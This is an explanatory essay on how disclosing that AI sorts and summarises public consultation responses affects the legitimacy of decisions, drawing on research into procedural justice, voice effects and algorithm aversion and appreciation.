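# Disclosing AI's role in public consultation: effects on the legitimacy of decisions, including decisions about AI

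## What AI mediation, disclosure and legitimacy mean

In a public consultation, a government, or sometimes a company, publishes a plan and invites anyone affected to comment before it decides. The British government runs around 600 a year, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), and some draw more than 100,000 responses. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the clippings into categories. Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, now do much of the reading and sorting, even when the subject is AI. Models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google processed more than 64,600 answers on Canada's AI policy, and human reviewers checked the results, according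 to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026).

Algorithmic mediation is the use of software to screen, sort, summarise or elicit what people say before decision-makers see it. Disclosure is when the body using the software tells people about it, and exposure is when a journalist or lawsuit reveals it instead. The question is whether disclosure makes people more or less willing to trust the process and accept the decision. This question is most pressing in an AI oversight process, meaning a procedure by which a public body or company decides how to govern, train or use AI, because some respondents will object to the same technology that sorts their responses. Few studies have tested the effects of disclosure directly in consultations. Much of the evidence comes from hiring, news and office work, and may not apply to consultations.

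### One comment, from inbox to decision

Suppose a nurse answers a government consultation on AI in hospitals. She says that a doctor should approve every automated diagnosis, and that the dictation software on her ward garbles the words of patients with strong accents. Thousands of people will make the first point, but perhaps four will make the second.

At the collection stage, AI can help her take part at all. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which draws on 50 cases in 22 countries, gives several examples. The Swiss city of Lugano used an IBM tool in 2019 to collect and transcribe about 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles. The European Commission used machine translation to take contributions in 24 languages, and residents of Bogotá can reach their city's participation platform through a WhatsApp chatbot. The OECD calls the part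 of government that citizens deal with the "front office" and its internal work the "back office". The nurse has a fair chance of noticing the software in the front office, because she types or talks to it. Once she submits her comment, it goes to the back office, and she will probably see nothing more until the government publishes a report.

Officials then remove spam, duplicates and abuse, and they have reason to. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, which opposes agencies' use of AI in rulemaking, describes an air pollution authority in Southern California that rejected a rule on gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. Software can catch near-identical texts quickly, but the people who sent them may have meant what they said, since campaigns give their supporters a text to send. In a British consultation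 on disability benefits, the Incubator for AI kept responses from one campaign website in the analysis and handled them separately. Officials can also use filters for political ends. Government Executive reported a warning from Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights that officials could just as easily tell a model to drop every comment that mentions race. If the nurse's comment disappeared at this stage, the staff who set the filter would know, but she would not, and neither would the minister, who sees only what is left.

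The next step is sorting, which means drawing up a list of themes and matching each comment to the themes it mentions. Consult, the tool that the Incubator for AI built for British departments, proposes a list for each question. The policy team adds, edits and removes themes, and the software then does the matching. The tool in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) works similarly, but its language model goes through shuffled batches of responses several times, and a further step merges the resulting lists. Officials read a random sample of the responses and correct the merged list. The tool then matches a theme to a comment only if most of several model runs produce that match. It also keeps a separate list of rare points that might matter for policy, which the department calls "golden insights", and the nurse's remark about accents is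 most likely to be picked up there.

The nurse's point about strong accents could easily get lost when themes are merged. At Cambridge, Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations documents on AI through an automated pipeline and got 57 overlapping themes, which they cut to nine using criteria they wrote themselves. The lesson in Leam's (2026) account, in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, is that "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". If an official merges "strong accents" into "accuracy of AI tools", the nurse's words remain in the database, but nobody reading the list of themes will suspect they are there.

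Human review, in which people who can correct AI output check it before anyone uses it, is the usual safeguard, but practices vary widely. The Department for Transport requires officials to review the list of themes but leaves a formal check of the matching optional. In the trial on disability benefits, 125 people checked the matching, and the median check took 19 seconds. Reviewers left the software's choices unchanged for 73% of responses, while pairs of reviewers agreed exactly on 65%. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that the tool does at least as well as people, but the comparison is biased in the software's favour because every reviewer started by editing its answer. Two people who separately edit the same answer tend to end up further from each other than either is from the original. Reviewers who began with a blank form might have chosen quite different themes.

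The matches then become a summary, which in Consult is a dashboard that shows how often each theme came up and lets officials open the original responses. The nurse's response adds one to the count for a common theme and, if the rarer point was also matched, one to the count for a rare theme. People choose whether to answer consultations, so these counts do not measure public opinion, and the Department for Transport advises its staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than give an exact percentage.

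At the Department for Transport, officials turn the summary into a draft report and go back to the responses for quotations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, by contrast, took some of its report's wording directly from its models' output. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has said that it may use AI to help it respond to comments as well as read them. Readers cannot reliably tell AI-generated text from an official's prose, so they depend on a note in the report to learn that AI was used in drafting.

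People normally still make the decision. According to *Consult*, the transparency record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, the tool makes no policy decisions and citizens do not interact with it. The tool can still matter greatly, because a minister with 100,000 responses reads the report rather than the responses, and anything the sorting leaves out of the report is also missing from the decision. Some agencies want to use AI for more than sorting responses. The US Department of Transportation has announced plans to draft rules with Google's Gemini model, as Skerry notes with alarm.

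The nurse might learn of this from the privacy notice. DSIT (2025) added an explanation to its own notice in July 2025 that AI may analyse and summarise responses. She might also ask. The group Governing for Impact used a comment on a proposed US rule to request that the agency reveal whether and how it had used AI, as one of its staff wrote in Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation. Or she might hear it from someone else, which is what exposure means here. An example involving grants rather than consultation responses comes from 2025, when staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, asked ChatGPT to judge in fewer than 120 characters whether humanities grants fell under diversity programmes. The public found out through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants, according to Government Executive.

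### Legitimacy that people believe in and legitimacy that a process deserves

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a body or decision is rightful and that everyone, including those who lose, should accept it. Those who lose are harder to convince. A nurse who gets the rule she wanted, for example, has little reason to ask how the ministry counted comments. A process has normative legitimacy if it deserves acceptance, whatever people believe about it.

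Perceived legitimacy can be higher or lower than a process deserves. If a faulty filter discards a tenth of all comments and nobody notices, perceived legitimacy stays high even though the process deserves much less. Trust can also fall for no good reason, as when a ministry sorts every comment carefully and checks the results but alarms people with a badly worded notice. Surveys measure belief, so a survey that finds lower trust after a disclosure cannot show whether the loss was deserved. Finding out requires examining what the software did to the comments.

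Even when studying what people believe, researchers have mostly measured attitudes related to legitimacy rather than legitimacy itself. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, only 21 of which concerned public administration. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, and they warn that researchers often use perception, attitude, acceptance and trust interchangeably, although acceptance, for instance, means willingness to use a system. None of these is quite the same as accepting a decision that goes against you. The nurse could trust the software to sort her comment correctly and still think that a ministry that asks for her opinion is obliged to have a person read it.

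Political scientists also divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which depends on who gets heard, from output legitimacy, which depends on what a decision delivers. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is careful, open and checkable by outsiders. Most algorithmic mediation happens in this middle part, but it also affects input and output. Machine translation brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out, while an overly strict spam filter shuts people out. If sorting buries the remark about accents, the hospital rule may turn out worse, which would reduce output legitimacy. AI can therefore improve one kind of legitimacy while weakening another, and a single question about "trust in the process" will not show which one changed.

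In psychology, procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision, as distinct from what it decides. People can think a procedure is fair but dislike the result, or the reverse.

Voice is the chance to state one's view to decision-makers before they decide. They do not have to follow that view, and in a 2023 OECD survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. This definition leaves open whether the nurse has voice if only software reads her words.

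Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's when the algorithm does at least as well. Preferring a person to software that does worse is sensible, so it does not count as algorithm aversion.

Algorithm appreciation is people's tendency to give advice more weight because they believe it comes from an algorithm. The same person may show appreciation on one task and aversion on another.

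Aversion is the harder of these to apply to a consultation. A list of themes cannot be checked against a later outcome, as a forecast can, and the Department for Transport concedes that experts legitimately disagree about how to analyse the same text. Anyone who attributes the public's distrust to algorithm aversion therefore needs to explain what "at least as well" means for analysing comments and provide evidence that the software meets that standard.

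### The disclosure effect and the process effect

In a hypothetical experiment, three groups read about the same consultation and rate its legitimacy from 0 to 100. The first group reads that officials read and sorted the comments, and its average rating is 60. The second group reads about a version in which AI sorted the comments, but the description doesn't mention the AI, and the average is 59. The third group reads the second group's description with an added sentence disclosing the AI's role, and the average is 52.

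The disclosure effect is the rating of an AI-mediated process when the body discloses the AI's role minus its rating when the body doesn't mention it (52 − 59 = −7). The process effect is the rating of a process described as AI-run minus the rating of one described as human-run (52 − 60 = −8). The two effects are close because most people who read nothing about who did the sorting assumed that people did it. They differ by one point because a few suspected software and rated the process lower.

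That gap could grow. The table compares these invented figures with figures for a second invented public, which has come to expect governments to use AI without mentioning it.

| | Public that assumes human work | Public that suspects AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-run, described as such | 60 | 60 |
| AI-run, unmentioned | 59 | 54 |
| AI-run, disclosed | 52 | 52 |
| Disclosure effect | −7 | −2 |
| Process effect | −8 | −8 |

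Both publics dislike machine sorting equally, so the process effect is the same. But the suspicious public has already lowered its rating by most of those points before the ministry discloses anything, and disclosure lowers it by only two more.

The two effects are useful for different decisions. A ministry choosing between hiring readers and using software, and planning to be open about it either way, needs to know the process effect. A ministry that has already used the software and is deciding whether to say so needs to know the disclosure effect. It also needs some estimate of the damage if it kept quiet and was found out, which neither effect includes.

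Many experiments measure only the process effect. They tell one group that a person did the work and another that an AI did, but they have no group that is told nothing, so they can't measure the effect of disclosure separately. The two effects are nearly equal for the first public in the table, but for the second the process effect is four times as large. The effect of disclosure can also be the larger of the two. If a mention of officials reminds people of a ministry they dislike, the group told nothing might give a score of 63, and disclosure would then lower the score by 11 points, while the process effect would still be 8.

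## Why having a say makes decisions easier to accept

People accept a decision more readily if they had a chance to speak before someone made it, and many do even when they lose. Psychologists call this the voice effect. New Jersey encountered it unexpectedly in the 1980s, when the state tried to relieve its courts by sending small car-accident claims to arbitration, an informal hearing whose verdict either side could reject. Instead, hearings became more common and cases took longer. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) attributes this to claims that lawyers would otherwise have settled in private. The share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, and litigants most often said they had wanted to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning the case or saving money.

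### Influence and respect

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker suggested an instrumental explanation, in which people value having a say because it may change the outcome. They distinguished decision control, which is power over the outcome, from process control, which is power over the evidence and arguments the decision-maker hears. A litigant gives the judge decision control but keeps a good deal of process control, and Thibaut and Walker thought people value process control because a well-argued case is more likely to win.

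Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added a relational account in the late 1980s. People depend on groups whose leaders could neglect or exploit them, so they look for signs of their standing in the group. An official who hears them out politely gives them such a sign, whatever the decision. MacCoun reviewed three decades of research and concluded that the voice effect has held up much better than the instrumental explanation of it.

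The two accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, because an authority that lets people influence a decision has also consulted them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley separated them in a laboratory experiment, *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). The experimenter set students a goal to work towards. Some could comment on the goal before it was final, some only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, as Thibaut and Walker would expect. But those who spoke too late to change anything still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did, and influence cannot explain that difference.

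Respect may not fully explain the effect either. The students who spoke too late to affect the decision were still talking to a person who had asked for their opinion, so they had both a listener and the relief of saying what they thought. The experiment can't show which of these mattered. In a consultation that only software reads, people still get that relief, but no person is listening to them.

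Influence still matters, though. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that people who have a voice come to expect to get what they want. An authority can also exploit people's wish to be heard. MacCoun describes a judge whose settlement conference had produced a deal the lawyers liked, but one client wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and let her tell her story, after which she agreed to the settlement. He may have been showing her kindness or manipulating her, but either way he improved her view of the process without changing the terms of the deal.

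### Leventhal's six criteria

Voice is only one part of a fair procedure. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria for fairness, and *What Is Procedural Justice?* (Tyler, 1988) defines each. Algorithmic mediation can affect all six.

| Criterion | Meaning | What sorting software can change |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | One list of themes applies to every comment, although repeated runs of a model can differ |
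| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | A tired or partisan reader has less influence, but whoever writes the filter has more |
| Accuracy | Solutions of objectively high quality | Software can get through every response, but merging themes can hide rare points |
| Correctability | A chance to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | Respondents seldom see how the software classified them, so they can't object |
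| Representation | Affected people take part in the process | Translation widens access, and strict filters narrow it |
| Ethicality | The process fits general standards of fairness and morality | Some people think that a government that asks for opinions owes them a human reader |

Consistency is the strongest argument for using software, and four early studies that Tyler reviews found that people cared about consistency most. But when Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents about their recent dealings with the police or the courts, he found seven things that each contributed to their sense of fairness, and consistency was not one of them. The seven were whether the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors and the absence of bias. A likely reason is that someone who has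 dealt with the police once has nothing to compare it with, and the same is true of someone who sends in a single comment. If so, respondents cannot see the main advantage of software for themselves.

People will probably judge the authorities' effort to be fair by asking why the ministry used a language model, since it makes no sense to ask whether the model itself was trying to be fair. In most cases "to read everything" and "to save money" are both true answers, but they give quite different impressions.

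### When voice frustrates, and when the outcome matters more

Voice can also leave people less satisfied than if they had never had a say. Folger, Rosenfield, Grove and Corkran found this "frustration effect" in 1979 among people who had spoken up, received a poor share anyway and then learned that their peers also thought it unfair. The effect does not follow every poor outcome, since Folger had found in 1977 that voice eased people's sense of injustice even when their outcome did not improve. Learning that others also think the outcome is unfair seems to make the difference.

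Consultations supply that information. When a report lists how many respondents raised each theme, people on the losing side can see how many others agreed with them, and software makes such counts easy to produce. A ministry that reports large majority support for a rule and then rejects it recreates Folger's conditions, whether people or software did the counting. Nobody appears to have tested this in a consultation.

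A more basic objection is that procedure matters much less than getting what you want. In *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction* (2016), Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson asked 975 Swedes to imagine that politicians were deciding whether to relax immigration rules. Some read that the politicians had followed the public debate closely before deciding, and others read that there had been no significant debate. Reading that politicians had followed the debate raised willingness to comply with the decision by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 3.1. The figures were 1.2 and 3.3 for trust in the politicians, and 0.6 and 5.2 for satisfaction with the decision. Once the researchers accounted for people's own preferences, it made no difference whether the politicians had followed majority opinion.

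The losers also doubted that anyone had listened. They rated the politicians 1.2 points less responsive than the winners did, although both groups read the same description of the politicians' conduct. The same thing happened in a real dispute over school closures in a Swedish suburb, where the researchers surveyed 214 protesting parents before and after the council offered a compromise. Beforehand, 95% opposed the plan. Afterwards, 47% were satisfied. Those parents became happier with local democracy, while the others' views of it did not change, although all of them had watched the same process.

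In some of the experiments in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016), the researchers gave Swedish school classes about $290 to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party, and varied how each class decided. Across 27 experiments, a favourable outcome typically raised acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did, even when that procedure was a direct vote. *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (Arnesen, 2017) likewise found that people thought a decision much more acceptable when it went their way.

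These results seem hard to reconcile with the older research. In American arbitration cases that MacCoun reviews, for example, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly related to their ratings of the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). But the older studies often relied on how fair people *thought* the procedure was, and the Swedish work shows that this opinion depends partly on who won. Many of them also concerned decisions about one person, such as a fine or a lawsuit, rather than a policy for everyone. A consultation is closer to the Swedish experiments, so I expect procedure to have modest effects in consultations.

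According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on its outcome, while their opinion of the institution that made it depends more on the procedure. Across 45 studies, procedure mattered most to people with bad outcomes. Any effect of disclosing AI's role should therefore be largest among these people, because they care most about the process, have a motive to find fault with it, and can object that software read the comments.

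### What changes when software does the reading

Suppose the nurse from the hospital consultation learns that a language model read her comment about strong accents and no official did. On the instrumental account, she should care whether her point still reached the minister. If the software passes on rare points as reliably as staff would, she has lost nothing, and if staff would have read only a sample, she may have gained. Colleagues who made the common point, that a doctor should approve every diagnosis, have even less to worry about, because misfiling one comment among thousands would not affect the result. Evidence of accuracy should reassure all of them, and human review should help to the extent that it catches mistakes.

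The relational account predicts that commenters will care whether anyone listened to them. Even a perfect record of their comments doesn't show that anyone did, so figures on the AI's accuracy would do little to reassure them, and people who made common points would feel as slighted as those who made unusual ones. A minister who read a few hundred randomly chosen comments and wrote about them might do more good than a better model, although the sample would hardly change the decision. MacCoun reports that fair treatment matters more to people who identify strongly with the group in charge, so a nurse who has worked in the public health service for twenty years might mind not being listened to more than a software company's lobbyist would.

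Neither account implies that a human reader is always valuable. MacCoun mentions members of the Los Angeles City Council who visibly ignored a lawyer's presentation and then ruled against his client. An appeal court later held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. A contractor who sorts thousands of photocopied clippings also gives the nurse little attention. What she loses when she learns about the software depends on what she had imagined. If she had pictured a minister reading her submission, an honest description of human sorting would disappoint her too.

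The timing of disclosure may also matter. Tyler, Huo and Lind found in 1999 that people choose the procedure they expect to get them the best outcome, but judge it afterwards by how they were treated. If a privacy notice mentions AI before the nurse writes, she might therefore wonder whether her point will get through. If she reads the same sentence in the final report, she might wonder whether anyone cared. This is an inference from research on disputes and has not been tested in a consultation.

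### Feeling heard by a machine

The closest experiment on being heard comes from personal support rather than government. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) separately varied whether a person or an AI wrote each reply and which of the two participants were told had written it. Replies written by an AI made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But believing that a reply came from an AI made people feel less heard.

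The AI's advantage over human repliers and the penalty for disclosing that a reply came from AI were about the same size and roughly cancelled out, Wakslak said in USC's (2024) announcement of the study. The penalty was smaller among people who liked AI in general. Outside raters attributed the AI's advantage to its offering sympathy and holding back on practical advice. The human repliers had no training in emotional support, so the advantage might shrink against professionals.

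The part of this result that favours AI mostly doesn't apply to a consultation. Yin and colleagues' participants got a warm, well-written reply, which could make up for the label. The nurse gets no reply from software that files her comment under a theme, so she has only the label to react to. She also wants the dictation software fixed, rather than sympathy. Every participant in the experiment read either a human or an AI label, so it measured something like a process effect rather than a disclosure effect.

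Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that when Yin and colleagues correctly labelled AI and human replies, people felt equally heard by both. It also describes a study of 25-minute conversations in which people benefited from talking about their feelings, whether they thought they were talking to a person or a chatbot. This supports the idea that part of the value of having a say comes from speaking, a benefit people would still get when speaking to software.

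Other findings are less encouraging for a ministry. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* summarises an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply, but readers found the replies labelled as human more empathetic. They also gave lower ratings to "human" replies that they suspected an AI had edited. The paper's own finding, stated in its title, suggests that good ratings for AI do not mean that people will choose it.

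Disclosing that a person worked with the AI may not help. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled "human", "AI" or "human + AI". They rated the "human" advice as more empathetic than the "AI" advice by 0.27 standard deviations, and more empathetic than the "human + AI" advice by 0.26. The differences in reliability ratings were similar, so the labels affected confidence in the content as well as perceived warmth. Most consultations that use AI would get the mixed label, because officials check at least some of the output. But the label doesn't specify what the person did, and a reader could take "human + AI" to mean that a doctor glanced at a chatbot's answer.

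### Job seekers and the right to appeal

A study of hiring tests the instrumental account more directly. If people value a fair procedure only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when mistakes are common. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would prefer to face. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

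A right to re-review raised the probability that applicants chose a system by 15.6 percentage points. The option of a human evaluation from the start added 12.9 points, an explanation 12.8 and an audit 6.8. None of these became noticeably more valuable as error rates rose. The effect of re-review changed by 0.1 points between the lowest and highest error rates, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2.

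A rough calculation shows that error correction can explain little of the value applicants placed on re-review. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised the probability of choosing a system by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each point of error. Suppose applicants value re-review only for reversing wrongful rejections, and believe it reverses a share *f* of them. Re-review should then be worth about 14*f* points when the error rate is 10% and 43*f* when it is 30%, a rise of 28.5*f*. The actual rise was at most about 2.2 points, so *f* could be no more than 0.08. At that share, re-review would be worth about one point when the error rate is 10%, but applicants valued it at 15.

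The calculation assumes that *f* stays the same. Applicants might instead suspect that an employer with a careless system also runs a careless appeal. The value of re-review might then not increase, even for people who care only about errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Another possible explanation is that people comparing two columns of features eight times in a row simply count the attractive ones. The result therefore counts against a simple version of the instrumental account, but it does not show that applicants wanted respect.

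Human involvement mattered most. Having a person make the final decision added 27 points, nearly the same as cutting errors from 30% to 10%, and this advantage did not grow with the error rate. In consultations, a person almost always makes the final decision even when AI is used, so this result does not imply a large penalty for AI there. A closer comparison is between two systems that both leave the final decision to a person. In one, the AI makes suggestions to that person. In the other, it screens applicants first, so nobody sees the applications it rejects, much as nobody may see a consultation comment that a filter removes. Applicants preferred the system with suggestions by only 3 points, and the gap did not widen as the AI made more mistakes.

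Hiring differs from consultation in ways that could raise or lower this figure. A respondent has less reason to worry about errors, because if her comment goes missing she usually loses only a small chance of influencing a policy, while a wrongly rejected applicant loses a possible job. But an applicant can try another employer, and a respondent can't take her comment to another government.

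## How people judge machine reading of human opinions

The job seekers in the hiring experiment wanted a person involved no matter how rarely the software made mistakes. Psychologists have wondered about preferences like this since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations better than human judges. Clinical psychologists reacted with disbelief, as Logg, Minson and Moore recount in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). For decades, stories like this were the main evidence that people distrust algorithms. When researchers ran experiments, some found distrust and others found the opposite.

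### Aversion after mistakes, appreciation before them

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw eight facts about each former student, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from those facts. In a practice round, some participants watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Those who practised saw the right answer after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in the next round.

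Across the three admissions studies, people's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's, so the model was the better choice. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them. Confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had seen only its forecasts, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own forecasts go wrong did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

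Inflated expectations cannot fully explain this difference. In another of the studies, people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Those with no practice expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place about 17. The real figures were six and two. Both fell far short of expectations, but people lost confidence only in the model. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may better explain the difference. They may have seen a person's errors as temporary and the model's as permanent.

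Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen an algorithm make any mistakes. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, the average guess of earlier participants and one pound short of the truth. Some read that this was the earlier participants' average, and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it from those participants' estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who went from 143 pounds to 153 had moved 50% of the way.

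On average, people moved 45% of the way toward advice they thought came from an algorithm and 30% of the way toward advice they thought came from people. The figures were 37% and 21% for predicting how high pop songs would chart, and 38% and 26% for predicting how a stranger would rate a potential date. Logg and colleagues described the dating experiment to 119 researchers, who predicted, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

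The weight experiment resembled a consultation in that the advice summarised what many people had said. Participants relied on this advice more when they thought software had done the summarising. But how much a person weighs is a question with a correct answer, and averaging the guesses didn't leave out anyone's personal account, whereas a summary of consultation responses can.

The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not yet seen the model perform either preferred it to human judgement or were indifferent. People's choices also depend on whose judgement the algorithm replaces. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. The tasks also differed in how much control people had. People who guessed the man's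 weight took advice and kept the final say, while the admissions officers had to choose one source for the whole paid round. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the team that ran the admissions studies, found that people use algorithms more if they can modify them even slightly.

People who respond to a consultation have some reasons to view the software favourably. They have not seen it make mistakes, and it replaces an official's reading rather than their own. Their view could change if a newspaper showed that the software had misfiled hundreds of comments, and the admissions studies suggest that people would forgive officials more readily for the same mistake. The studies also point to a difficulty with letting respondents check how the software classified their comments. People value being able to correct errors, but seeing those errors could make them view the software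 less favourably.

Officials may be harder to convince than the public. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 70 national security professionals and to a sample of ordinary people. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people who received an algorithm's advice.

### Capability and the need for personal treatment

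None of these experiments put participants in the position of the student or the man in the photograph, whom the algorithm was assessing. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pools the results of many experiments, including some that did. According to MIT Sloan, it draws on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human if they think the AI is more capable and see no need for the task to take account of them as individuals, and that otherwise they prefer the human.

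To test this, coders rated each task in the studies on both conditions. The table gives the average preference in standard deviations, with the tasks split at the median rating. Positive numbers mean people preferred AI.

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

People prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting, according to MIT Sloan. Results vary widely even for tasks of this type. The expected range for 80% of them is −0.26 to +0.66, where negative values mean a preference for humans, so a new experiment could easily find that people prefer a human. In this research, "aversion" means any preference for humans, even over AI that is less capable.

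An emotional subject does not seem to be enough to put people off AI. When the authors sorted tasks by how emotional they were rather than by the need for personal treatment, people showed no clear preference between humans and AI on emotional tasks at which AI seemed capable. Whether people want someone to consider their particular case matters more. In a small example from the admissions studies, participants thought people were better than the model at treating each case individually and at spotting exceptions when the cases were students, but not when they were US states.

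The studies mostly concern other subjects, such as hiring, medicine and news, so placing consultation work in the table takes some guesswork. Counting identical campaign emails probably belongs in the top left cell, since software is good at it and nobody needs individual attention for a text that thousands of others also sent. Understanding why a nurse worries about patients with strong accents belongs on the right. A single consultation involves both tasks. If the notice reads only "we used AI to analyse responses", readers have to guess which task the software did, and the nurse will probably imagine it working on her own comment.

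### The belief that algorithms ignore context

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, found that people judged decisions about employees less fair when an algorithm made them than when a person made identical decisions. The researchers traced this to a belief that algorithms are reductionist, in that they turn a person's qualities into numbers and ignore the circumstances around those numbers. An employee might accept that software counts her sales correctly and still object that it doesn't account for the month she spent training a new colleague.

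The evidence for this explanation is correlational. People who thought the process was reductionist also tended to think it unfair, and those who thought it unfair reported less commitment to the employer. Someone who dislikes algorithms for another reason might give all of these answers, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. But the result shows that removing human bias, one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, is not enough to make a procedure seem fair.

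Keeping a person in charge may help. In four studies in *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, people playing job applicants thought selection by an algorithm was less fair than selection by a human, whether or not the human had an algorithm's help. Biały and colleagues likewise report more public support for AI that adds to human abilities than for AI that replaces human judgement. The "human + AI" label on medical advice did not help, perhaps because it did not make clear that a person was in charge.

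The belief that algorithms ignore context is only partly right about consultations. A language model processes the whole of a nurse's comment, including the details about her patients and ward, which a formula based on sales figures could not do. The context is lost later, when comments are merged into broad themes, and a human analyst using the same themes would lose it too. If the nurse blames the software, her complaint about the process is fair, but replacing the software with people wouldn't solve the problem. A longer list of themes might, and so might having an official read the unusual comments in full.

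### Summaries with and without labels

People may believe that machines miss what matters and still prefer a machine's summary when they read one. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, showed 275 Australians part of a simulated conversation between a doctor and a patient's granddaughter, and two summaries of it, one by a general practitioner and one by GPT-4. Of the participants, 70.9% preferred to receive the AI summary, the same share thought it captured the key issues better, and 61.8% found it more empathetic or patient-centred. Some liked that the AI summary used "has" dementia where the doctor had written "suffers from".

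The researchers did not tell participants which summary came from AI. When asked to guess, 53.8% of participants were right, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 70.9% therefore measures how people judged the text, not how they react to learning that AI wrote it. It also comes from a single pair of short summaries, so a different doctor might have done better.

The missing label could matter. In the same survey, 42.2% said that suspecting a summary was AI-generated would reduce their trust in it, while 24.7% said it would not. Yet most participants who correctly identified the AI summary still thought it was better. People may overestimate how much a label would affect them, or those who recognise AI writing may be the ones who like it. Participants were also only guessing which summary was AI-generated, and a guess is weaker evidence than being told by the clinic.

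Three quarters of these participants agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information. The participants could compare both summaries with the conversation, but someone who reads a consultation report can't check for omissions without going through the responses. A well-written summary could therefore persuade readers even if it was incomplete.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, varied what readers knew about how a text was produced. They recruited 69 people with experience of machine learning to judge the abstracts, or opening summaries, of research papers. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by a small language model, and a version the model wrote from the full paper. The researchers told about half of the readers which version they were reading and asked the others to guess. Those who guessed were right 35 times out of 98, about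 what chance would produce, and recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to +2.

| Version of the abstract | Readers guessed the source | Readers knew the source |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

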